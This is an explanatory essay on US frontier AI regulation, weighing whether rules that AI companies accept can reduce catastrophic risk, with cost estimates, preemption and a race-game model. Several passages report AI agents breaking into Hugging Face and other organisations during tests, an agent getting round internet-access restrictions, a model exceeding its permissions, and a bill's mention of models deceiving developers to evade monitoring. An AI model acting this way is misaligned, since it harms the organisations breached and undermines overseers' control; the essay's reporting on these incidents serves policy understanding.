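# Can AI regulation that companies accept reduce catastrophic risk, or must good regulation cost them money?

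## What is the disagreement about?

Frontier AI regulation is law meant to prevent disasters that the most capable AI models might cause, and it applies to the few companies that train those models. As of December 2026, the United States has no such federal law, though California and New York have passed their own. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump in September. A new Congress with Democratic majorities will consider binding rules in January.

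Some of the companies are asking for those rules. On 30 November Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, urged Congress to require risk assessments, place outside evaluators inside AI companies and give the government power to halt a model's development, according to *‘Beyond our control’* in The Business Times. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had asked in September for mandatory national rules, including evaluations that a finished model must undergo before release, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

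Many of the people who worry most about catastrophe think this is too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) reported that safety experts expected Amodei's plan to leave the most dangerous advances untouched, and that Representative Greg Casar responded by calling for an outright ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". A safety group had made the same complaint about a bipartisan draft bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

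People who want regulation to reduce the risk from AI disagree about what it can do and what a legislature will pass, and this disagreement underlies their disputes over particular bills. Some treat a company's support for a rule as a bad sign, because they think a rule that worked would cost the company money and the company would fight it. Others would rather have a modest rule that companies accept than a strong one that never passes.

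### Who the rules cover, and against what

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Lawmakers usually identify these companies by how much computation they use in training. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the leading bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a company qualifies once it trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers that, over the previous three years, also took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

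Catastrophic risk is the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass casualties, damage on the scale of billions of dollars, or loss of human control. California's law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures and counts the harm only if it comes from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

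Campaigners for a ban are often worried about something much larger, human extinction. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the companies themselves see "a good chance that human life ends" if they build superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. A rule might reduce the risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack by a fair amount but barely change the risk of extinction, so two people who agree on a rule's effects can still disagree about whether it reduces catastrophic risk.

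Economists usually explain a company's failure to prevent all this on its own by calling the harm an externality, meaning that it falls on other people and so does not enter the company's accounts. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, the patients bear the loss, and the developer bears only as much of it as courts, customers or investors impose. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that pauses to be careful may lose ground to one that does not. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) harshly criticizes Amodei but agrees with him that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom".

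### The kinds of rule

Lawmakers have several ways to make the developer bear the loss or to prevent it, listed here in order of how much each one intervenes in a company's decisions.

1. *Transparency.* The developer must publish its safety plan and test results, and nobody tells it how safe to be. California's SB 53 works largely this way. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, points to the gap: a company could lawfully announce that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks, and it can drop a promise by posting a new version of its policy.

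2. *Incident reporting.* The developer must tell an authority when something goes seriously wrong. SB 53 allows 15 days, according to a release from the California State Senate. The FRONTIER Act's list of critical incidents includes theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model what it is), loss of control, and a model's deceiving its own developer to get round monitoring. A reporting duty sets no required level of safety either, so it too counts as a transparency rule.

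3. *Independent audit.* An outside body checks whether the developer does what a law or its own safety plan requires. The FRONTIER Act has two versions. A large developer would hire an auditor every year to check that it follows its own plan. A very large one would also retain a government-licensed verifier to judge whether the plan and its execution are good enough, which under the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company with a bad plan could pass the annual audit simply by following the plan; the verifier ought to fail it.

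4. *Liability.* The developer pays for harm after the fact. SB 53 creates no new liability. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes two federal bills that would allow lawsuits against developers over hacking by AI systems. Of all the tools this one goes most directly at the externality, since it moves other people's losses into the company's accounts.

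5. *Licensing before release.* The developer may not put a model on the market until it has satisfied an authority. A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would make release conditional on taking part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme, with steep daily fines for violators, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

6. *Power to halt.* An official may stop the development, release or internal use of a model. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce this power in an emergency. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A ban on superintelligence, which Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed, goes further still, because it leaves no official to decide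 case by case.

This order reflects how intrusive each measure is, which is only loosely related to how much it improves safety or costs companies. A halt power that no Secretary ever uses does not reduce anyone's profits. A liability rule with large damages might worry a company's board more than a licence that every applicant gets.

### Ceilings and floors

Any federal rule also raises the question of what happens to state law. Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption, by setting either a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling bars states from adopting stricter rules, while a floor overrides only weaker state rules.

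When its sponsors introduced it in July, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November its Democratic co-author, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed making the federal requirements a minimum that states could exceed.

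A federal law can add protection or remove it, depending on whether it sets a floor or a ceiling for state rules. Suppose a state requires independent audits, and Congress then passes a duty to publish safety plans. If the federal law is a floor, the public gets both. If it is a ceiling that covers audits, the public gains the plans but loses the audits. Even a temporary ceiling may matter because AI changes so fast. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said of the length of the bill's preemption clause, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

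### The cost argument

People who distrust rules that the industry supports reason roughly like this:

1. A measure that substantially reduces catastrophic risk also reduces a frontier developer's profits.
2. Frontier developers oppose rules that reduce their profits.
3. Therefore the rules that frontier developers support do not substantially reduce catastrophic risk.

If every effective rule is costly, and companies oppose every costly rule, it follows that no effective rule has their support. But both premises have to hold without exception, which is a demanding condition. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 of 100 effective rules are costly and that companies oppose nine in ten of the costly ones. They then oppose 81 of the 100 and may leave as many as 19 unopposed. Company support is still a reason for suspicion, but it does not prove that a rule is ineffective, so somebody has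 to read the particular bill to judge it.

It is also hard to say what counts as support, because a company can praise regulation in general while working against each particular regulation. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, suspected OpenAI of this in 2025, when the company argued that federal or international commitments should excuse it from California's rules. He thought its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down", according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

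If public support does count, Amodei's request is a problem for the cost argument, because a power to halt models is among the most intrusive forms of regulation. A defender of the argument could reply that officials would rarely use the power, or that Anthropic expects to gain from it. Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow.

### The compromise argument

The case for taking what the companies will accept starts from politics:

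1. Frontier developers can often defeat rules that they oppose.
2. Defeat leaves no rule, or a worse one.
3. Therefore a weaker rule that passes does more good than a stronger rule that the companies fight.

Arnold and Toner (2024) wrote in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* that regulating AI over industry objections "was always going to be a tall order". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed earlier fights over preemption and concluded that federal regulation is most likely when its advocates can strike a deal with an industry coalition.

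Salib (2025) gives the clearest defence of the second premise in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*. Salib, a law professor, was defending New York's RAISE Act, then awaiting the governor's signature. The bill required large developers to publish a safety plan and take appropriate precautions against disasters. He wrote that if laws like this fail, the likely result is worse law or none. He was answering critics who found the bill vague, hard to enforce and better left to Congress, not people who wanted a tougher one, but his test applies to them too. Under that test, it makes sense to reject a modest bill only if you can describe a better one and have reason to think someone will offer it.

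Beyond its two stated premises, the argument requires that the weaker rule do some good and not get in the way of a stronger one later. A federal ceiling could block a stronger rule outright. In its analysis of the bipartisan draft from June, the Institute for Law & AI judged that Congress should not pass the bill as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". The argument also depends on what "often" means in the first premise. If the companies sometimes lose, the choice depends on how often they lose and on how much more the stronger rule would achieve.

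The two arguments conflict less than the people who make them tend to think. Someone who believes that every rule the companies support is weak can still have reason to vote for one, as long as they think a weak rule reduces the risk a little rather than not at all.

### Supported, cheap and weak

Much of the confusion comes from treating three claims as one: that companies support a rule, that it costs them little, and that it does little for safety. A rule is industry-friendly if leading frontier developers publicly support or accept it, whatever it costs them. It is low-cost if it takes little from their profits, whether or not they support it. Either kind of rule could reduce risk a lot or a little.

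Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation towards its interest and away from the public's. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made this charge against Amodei's plan. In his view the plan would create "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and smaller firms cannot, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. On this account, a company supports a rule that costs it money because the rule hurts its rivals more. If that happens often, the second premise of the cost argument is doubtful.

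Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a group that advocates regulation, worries instead that the industry will shape the rules to suit itself. She argues that executives can no longer oppose every rule, so their next best move is to get into "the driver's seat". Rules that suit the industry may well cost it little.

The economist who devised the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory of regulation applied it in Reason to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday liquor sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported the ban because it removed their legal competition. The bootleggers' motive does not determine whether such a law reduces drinking.

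The table therefore puts cost and effectiveness on separate axes, with one type of rule in each cell. These placements are illustrative, and people on either side might disagree with them.

| | Effective against catastrophic risk | Ineffective against catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Costly to the developer | A licence before release, which the authority refuses to models that fail demanding safety tests | A lengthy compulsory audit with no agreed standard to check against |
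| Cheap for the developer | Prompt incident reports to an agency that can act on them | A duty to publish a safety plan, whatever the plan contains |

People who make the cost argument believe that the cheap and effective cell is empty or nearly empty, which restates their first premise. People who make the compromise argument can accept that every cell contains possible rules, but they claim that no rule in the costly and effective cell could pass over the companies' opposition. Their argument also requires at least one cheap rule that reduces risk, even if it reduces it too little to count as effective.

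Even if every good rule costs companies money, a rule can be costly and still be ineffective. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued on the same panel as Fiefia that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure. He speaks for the industry, but he has a point, since an expensive audit that measures the wrong thing would not make anyone safer.

Logic cannot fill in the table. The dispute turns on these matters of fact:

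- whether the measures that most reduce catastrophic risk must take a large share of profit, or whether some of them are cheap;
- whether companies oppose rules according to what they lose, or according to what they lose relative to their rivals;
- how often companies defeat the rules they oppose, and what legislatures do after a defeat;
- how much the rules that companies have accepted actually reduce the risk;
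- whether a weak law makes a stronger one easier to pass or harder.

People close to the process assess the political prospects differently. Nat Purser, whose research institute supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that she sees "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress". Fiefia had no confidence that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within twelve months, and Alan Butler, a privacy advocate on the same panel, did not expect a president to sign one in that time.

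## Why would an effective safety rule cost a company money, and how much?

Another week of testing or another security engineer costs a company money and makes a disaster slightly less likely. Some of this spending pays for itself, because the company would bear part of the damage from a disaster through lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price. A company that wants the highest possible profit therefore spends on safety until another dollar would reduce its expected loss (the size of a loss multiplied by its probability) by only a dollar.

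A rule that asks for no more than this costs the company only the paperwork, but it doesn't make anyone safer either. A rule that changes the company's behaviour pushes it past its stopping point, where each further dollar saves it less than a dollar, and so its profit falls. If the extra step had been profitable, the company would already have taken it. (This takes the behaviour of rivals as given; a rule that binds all of them at once can change the sum.)

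### A two-billion-dollar measure

Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety measure costs a frontier developer $2 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 to 0.5 per cent. The disaster would cause $1,000 billion of harm, and the company would bear $100 billion of it.

| | Expected saving each year | Saving minus the $2 billion cost |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 0.005 × $100 billion = $0.5 billion | a loss of $1.5 billion |
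| Society, including the company | 0.005 × $1,000 billion = $5 billion | a gain of $3 billion |

The measure is well worth having, but a company that considers only its profit will not pay for it. A law requiring the measure is good, even though it leaves the company $1.5 billion a year worse off.

The company would act without being required to only if its own expected saving were at least $2 billion. If L is the company's share of the harm, then 0.005 × L must be at least $2 billion, so L must be at least $400 billion, or 40 per cent of the total. Courts would struggle to impose that much, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Once a disaster has bankrupted it, any further harm to other people costs its shareholders nothing.

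The gap between private and public interest therefore widens with the size of the disaster. A large developer could survive a judgment for $1 billion, the minimum damage for a catastrophic risk under California's law. If courts reliably made it pay, it would already count most of that harm as its own cost. Lawsuits couldn't make it pay for human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. The argument that effective rules must cost companies money is more convincing for the disasters that campaigners for a ban fear than for the smaller ones that existing laws describe.

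### Small steps and large ones

An effective rule therefore costs the company something. That alone doesn't justify distrusting rules that companies accept, because a company may not bother to fight a rule that costs it very little.

Write π(s) for the company's profit when it spends s on safety, and s* for the amount it would choose for itself. Profit peaks at s*, and the top of a smooth peak is nearly flat. If a rule makes the company spend slightly more than s*, by an amount δ, its profit falls by roughly

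loss ≈ ½ × |π″(s*)| × δ²

where π″(s*) measures how sharply profit curves at the peak. Economists call this a second-order loss. It depends on the square of the step, so a step one-tenth as large costs one-hundredth as much.

The public's gain shrinks much more slowly. The company stops spending more on safety when the last dollar saves it only one dollar. If the company bears a tenth of the harm, as in the example above, that same dollar saves society ten dollars.

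Suppose the company's saving from each extra dollar starts at a dollar and falls by ten cents with every further $100 million it spends. A rule that makes it spend an extra $100 million then saves it $95 million, leaving it $5 million worse off, while society's expected losses fall by $950 million. A rule that makes it spend an extra $900 million brings spending to the best level for society, where the last dollar saves society exactly a dollar, but leaves the company $405 million worse off. The smaller rule provides nearly a fifth of the larger rule's benefit to society at about an eightieth of the loss to the company.

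This only works for measures that a company already uses to some extent and can adjust by degrees, such as the number of weeks it spends on testing. The $2 billion measure was all or nothing and returned 25 cents on the dollar to the company, so the company could not make a small, nearly free increase. The decision whether to release a model is often all or nothing too. And if a company spends nothing on a precaution because even the first dollar would not pay for itself, a rule requiring it costs real money from the start. So the first premise of the cost argument is safe if it means only that an effective rule costs something. Whether such a rule costs a lot depends on how much of the available safety comes in small steps.

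A useless rule can cost a company more than a useful one. Pointless paperwork saves the company nothing, so the company loses every dollar it spends on it. With the figures above, $100 million of useful testing leaves the company $5 million worse off, while $100 million of useless forms costs it the full $100 million. A company that opposed rules in proportion to its losses would oppose the forms twenty times as strongly.

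Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, criticized the RAISE Act for this sort of waste. The June 2025 version of the bill required regular outside audits and forbade the release of unreasonably risky models. He argued that the second duty was redundant because a thorough audit would already have caught an unreasonable risk. But an audit that checks a developer against its own plan can miss flaws in the plan. He is still right to ask what each duty adds, which can't be judged from the total cost of compliance.

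### What compliance costs

A safety rule can cost a developer money in two ways. Compliance cost is what it spends on staff, paperwork, tests and audits. Delay cost is the profit it loses by training, releasing or selling a model later than it wanted, or never. Levine (2025) makes a similar division for the whole economy in *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, a Cato Institute paper that urges states to hold back on regulation. He counts the cost of administering a rule, the output that people forgo because of it and, in the long run, the products that never appear. Most published estimates cover compliance cost, which is far easier to measure.

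The official cost estimates for SB 53 cover the state's spending, not developers'. The California Legislature's analysis lists items such as running CalCompute, a planned public computing facility, and enforcing whistleblower protections. The most useful figure for what developers would pay is an informal one from *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander.

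Alexander considered the duties that SB 53 and the RAISE Act share, chiefly publishing safety policies and testing models for dangerous abilities. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already run such tests, have budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. Allowing for higher salaries, he estimated that testing would cost a big company $25 million. He expected training GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so testing would cost at most 0.1 per cent as much. People who had worked at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure of 1 per cent of training costs instead, or $250 million to $750 million.

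These percentages depend heavily on the guess about training costs. If a model cost $2.5 billion to train, the $25 million of testing alone would be 1 per cent of that cost.

*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to the essay, argues that a company can't keep safety work separate from the rest of its business, because evaluators need engineers' time, lawyers need answers, and everyone else's work slows down. The writer thinks Facebook's legal department, with about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, slows the business by far more than its 2.5 per cent share of the staff would suggest. That is plausible, though the reply doesn't measure the effect. It also concedes that Facebook presumably finds the lawyers worth having, so they are an example of caution that a company pays for voluntarily. The 1 per cent figure already included something for delay and complexity,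 so the two writers disagree less than they seem to.

Rinehart, who publishes with the American Enterprise Institute, used several language models to estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with New York's June 2025 bill. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The highest first-year estimate comes to about $283,000 at $100.61 an hour, the wage that economists working for California assumed for lawyers in a separate study of privacy rules. Asking language models is a weak method, and Rinehart treats the spread of answers as a sign of how uncertain the burden is. More seriously, the estimates cover only staff time and leave out any sales lost on a model that the bill would have kept off the market.

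Government estimates of paperwork are not much more reliable. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, looked at a reporting rule for frontier developers that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. Officials expected it to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each if all 15 had to report. Industry groups called this far too low, and one technology executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. Rinehart also cites a 2018 review by Congress's auditors, which found that one federal paperwork estimate was as much as $270 million too low and another was more than 12 million hours too high.

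The most detailed estimate for Europe is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). This nonprofit wanted strict duties on general-purpose models, the EU's term for models that can serve many uses, and it costed the European Parliament's draft, which was the most demanding text then under negotiation. The final law differs. Its calculation had three parts:

- *Internal evaluation.* Five extra staff on San Francisco salaries would work for three months on a model trained with 10^24 operations, and for a third longer with every tenfold increase in computation. The cost runs from €362,500 to €644,042 per model.
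- *External evaluation.* Outside experts would charge €101,162 for the smaller model and €410,201 for one trained with 10^26 operations.
- *Documentation and quality management.* A flat €360,000, based largely on the European Commission's own assessment of the AI Act in 2021.

Compliance would cost about €0.8 million in total for the smaller model and €1.4 million for the larger one. The investment in the model rises much faster, from €61 million to almost €2 billion, so compliance falls from 1.34 per cent of the investment to 0.07 per cent. The authors described these figures as back-of-the-envelope calculations. They left out the cost of precautions that companies already took, such as training models to avoid harmful speech, which is correct if the aim is to estimate what the law adds.

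Revenue gives a sense of scale, though the best recent figures are weakly sourced. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relied on unnamed sources. Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) relied on one unnamed source for revenue at the end of July. Both figures are annualised, meaning they project a recent rate of sales over a full year. New York and California reserve some duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The table compares the higher estimates with that threshold and with the two companies' revenue.

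| Estimate | Cost to one developer | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $65 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York bill of June 2025, first-year staff time | $283,000 | 0.06% | 0.0004% |
| Proposed federal reporting rule, the executive's upper figure | $815,500 a year | 0.16% | 0.001% |
| Draft EU duties, one model at 10^26 operations | €1.4 million | about 0.3% | under 0.003% |
| Alexander's figure for testing | $25 million | 5% | 0.04% |
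| AI company staff's figure, including some delay | $250–750 million | not comparable | 0.4–1.2% |

Even if the first three estimates are ten times too low, the costs would be very small for a company with $65 billion in revenue. A developer that spends nearly all its revenue on computing has less to spare than the table suggests. But compliance cost alone does not explain why a leading company would fight any of these rules.

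### The $600 billion estimate

Opponents of state AI laws often cite a much larger figure. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive, estimated the benefit of federal preemption at about $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. People in Washington were still citing the number in late November 2026, when Broadband Breakfast pointed out that it rests on the group's own assumptions.

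CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) sets out those assumptions. The smaller part of the total, $39 billion, comes from cheaper government contracts. CCIA expects the federal government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade, and found in its own research that AI makes the workers who use it 15 per cent more productive. It assumes that uniform rules would raise the use of AI by 20 per cent. Multiplying 15 per cent by 20 per cent gives a 3 per cent saving on that spending.

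The other $561 billion is tax revenue, which CCIA badly miscalculated. It took a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American output by 1.5 per cent by 2035. It then applied the usual federal tax share of 17.3 per cent and credited the entire result to preemption. Its table treats the economy with AI's gains as the one "with federal preemption" and the official baseline as the one without it. That makes sense only if AI would add nothing to growth for ten years under state laws, but CCIA claims only that adoption would "slow significantly".

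If the 20 per cent that CCIA used for contracts also applied to taxes, the $561 billion would shrink to $112 billion and the total to about $151 billion, a quarter of the headline figure. The 20 per cent is itself an assumption. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Penn Wharton's own estimate was that all of AI's effects together would reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same decade, with a warning that it was too early for such projections. That is less than the $561 billion CCIA attributed to preemption's effect on taxes alone.

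Six months earlier, the same economist had reached a very different total of at most $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). Between the two versions, the assumed productivity gain fell from 25 to 15 per cent, which cut the savings on contracts from $65 billion to $39 billion. The tax gain nearly tripled, partly because the first version added the same $120 billion to output every year, while in the second the addition grew over time. The estimate is a poor guide to policy because it changes so much with the assumptions behind it.

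The estimate would be a poor guide to the cost of catastrophe rules even if its arithmetic were sound. The savings would go to the Treasury, so they are weak evidence of what a developer loses. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and state AI laws cover matters as different as deepfakes, chatbot disclosure and algorithmic discrimination. Alexander's essay distinguishes Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination from SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Colorado's law requires yearly assessments from schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions, so it could plausibly slow adoption across the economy. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to a few companies that build frontier models.

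### What delay costs

A safety rule costs a frontier developer large sums mainly by delaying releases. The Future Society's analysis allowed more than five months for the internal evaluation of a 10^26 model and estimated the cost at €644,042, all in salaries. That might be fair if the company could run the evaluation alongside its other work, but if the release had to wait, salaries would be a trivial part of the cost.

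In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026).

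Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside evaluations of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

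OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in a training run got round a restriction on its internet access. The company announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

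We can only guess how much these decisions would cost. A training pause does not stop sales of existing models, so the main loss is the income that the next model would have added. If OpenAI's annual revenue is $70 billion, an unconfirmed figure, and a new model would raise it by a tenth, that model would add $7 billion a year. A two-week delay would then cost about $270 million in sales, and a month's delay about $580 million, minus what the company would have spent serving the new customers. The two-week figure is more than ten times Alexander's estimate for testing. The loss would be larger if customers moved to a rival during the delay and stayed there, but it may be close to nothing if the delayed work was not holding up the release.

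State fines look very small beside such sums. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Morrison Foerster gives New York's limits as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that feared only the fine would pay it rather than delay a valuable model by a month. Any further deterrence would have to come from bad publicity, lawsuits and the threat of tougher laws.

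The pauses support the claim that safety is expensive, since the companies gave up weeks of work on their most valuable products. No law required the pauses, so they also count against the claim that companies pay for safety only when a law makes them.

How much they count against it depends on why the companies stopped. In the model at the start of this section, a profit-seeking company pays for any precaution that saves it more than it costs. After a public break-in, another one would have lost OpenAI many customers and much goodwill among legislators, so the pause may have been good business. The same goes for GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers do not want a model that exceeds its permissions. The companies' leaders may also have cared about the public's safety for its own sake, but if a pause served both profit and safety, we can't infer from it how much they would give up for safety alone.

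The pauses also affect how to count the cost of a future law, because a law costs a company only what it adds to what the company would have done anyway. If a law had required OpenAI to stop for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, it would have added almost no cost, because the company paused voluntarily. The same requirement would have added a real cost in June, before anything had gone wrong in public.

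## When can a rule reduce risk without reducing profits?

The argument that an effective rule must cost a company money assumes that the rule won't change how rivals behave, that the company already knows the cheapest way to be safe, and that customers can already tell how safe its product is. Where one of these assumptions is wrong, a rule can reduce risk without reducing the profits of the companies that obey it, and can even increase them.

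### A race between two companies

Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to develop their next model cautiously or fast. The table gives invented profits in billions of dollars.

| | B is cautious | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | A 8, B 8 | A 3, B 10 |
| A is fast | A 10, B 3 | A 5, B 5 |

If B is cautious, A earns 10 by being fast and 8 by being cautious. If B is fast, A earns 5 by being fast and 3 by being cautious. A therefore earns more by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both are fast and earn 5 each, although they would earn 8 each if both were cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies after the Hugging Face break-in.

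A law that makes both companies cautious raises each one's profit by 3 and reduces the risk. Either company could still gain 2 by cheating, so the expected penalty must be more than 2. With profits in the billions, SB 53's fines would be far too small to deter cheating.

This depends on two cautious companies earning more than two fast ones. They might, because racing companies buy computing power in a hurry and replace models that have not yet earned back their cost, and a disaster at one company could lead to lawsuits and bans against both. But customers might value rapid progress so much that two fast companies earn 9 each. Then there is no dilemma, and the law costs each company 1. Unequal companies may also disagree about the same law. A leader that fears being overtaken gains from a slowdown that preserves the ranking, while a follower that was catching up loses. This is one way to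 read Karpf's remark that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow.

In this game, a rule can still be strict enough to reduce profits. Once both companies have reached the level of caution that is best for them jointly, any further caution costs them money, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

A law that caps risk rewards a company for becoming safer by letting it move faster, which a plain speed limit does not do. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours a risk cap enforced by third-party assessors, and gives less than 1 per cent existential risk per month as an example. A risk of 1 per cent per month would still compound to about 11 per cent over a year. The paper warns that such a scheme needs more preparation than cruder limits and may be hard to run competently.

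### A rival outside the rule

If the law covers only A, B stays fast. A then earns 3, down from 5 with no law, while B earns 10. A therefore has good reason to fight the law, and B to praise it.

If the law covers two companies but not a third, the covered companies can still come out ahead. Each gains 3 from mutual caution, so it benefits overall if the outsider takes less than 3 from it. How much the outsider takes depends mainly on how far behind it is. A rival a year behind will not win many customers during a two-month delay, but one two weeks behind might.

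American politicians worry about China, a rival that American law cannot reach. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies dominate the frontier and that China is so far behind that the West could slow down without losing its lead. Besides relying on that lead, Amodei wants to hold China back by restricting its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Neither government showed much interest in slowing down when he proposed it in September. Alberto recounts that Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

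Domestic companies could try to reach an agreement among themselves, but antitrust law may forbid it. Felstead (2026) warned of this in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that people inside the companies share this worry, and that Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination they allow. The worry is reasonable, since competitors who agree to delay their products look a lot like a cartel. Some of the extra 3 billion might come from customers who wait longer or pay more. A statute would remove the legal obstacle, but those customers would still be worse off.

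### What the companies did and said

Anthropic used to promise, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In the game above, this was a promise to be cautious even if that meant earning 3. The February 2026 version of the policy dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The race game predicts this change, because promising caution is expensive when competitors don't do the same, and the new condition limits the promise to times when keeping it would cost Anthropic little.

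Seven months later the company's chief executive asked everyone to slow down together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable swarm of agents, as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could cause a catastrophe within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's.
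2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, but the second required the whole industry to take part. Amodei expected coordinated pacing to buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is the prisoner's dilemma argument for a binding rule.

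Within nine hours, the four biggest companies had endorsed a slower pace, "even at a cost", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns a competing AI company, wrote "Dario is right", according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details were unfinished, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The next day, Altman added that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework, but that companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption.

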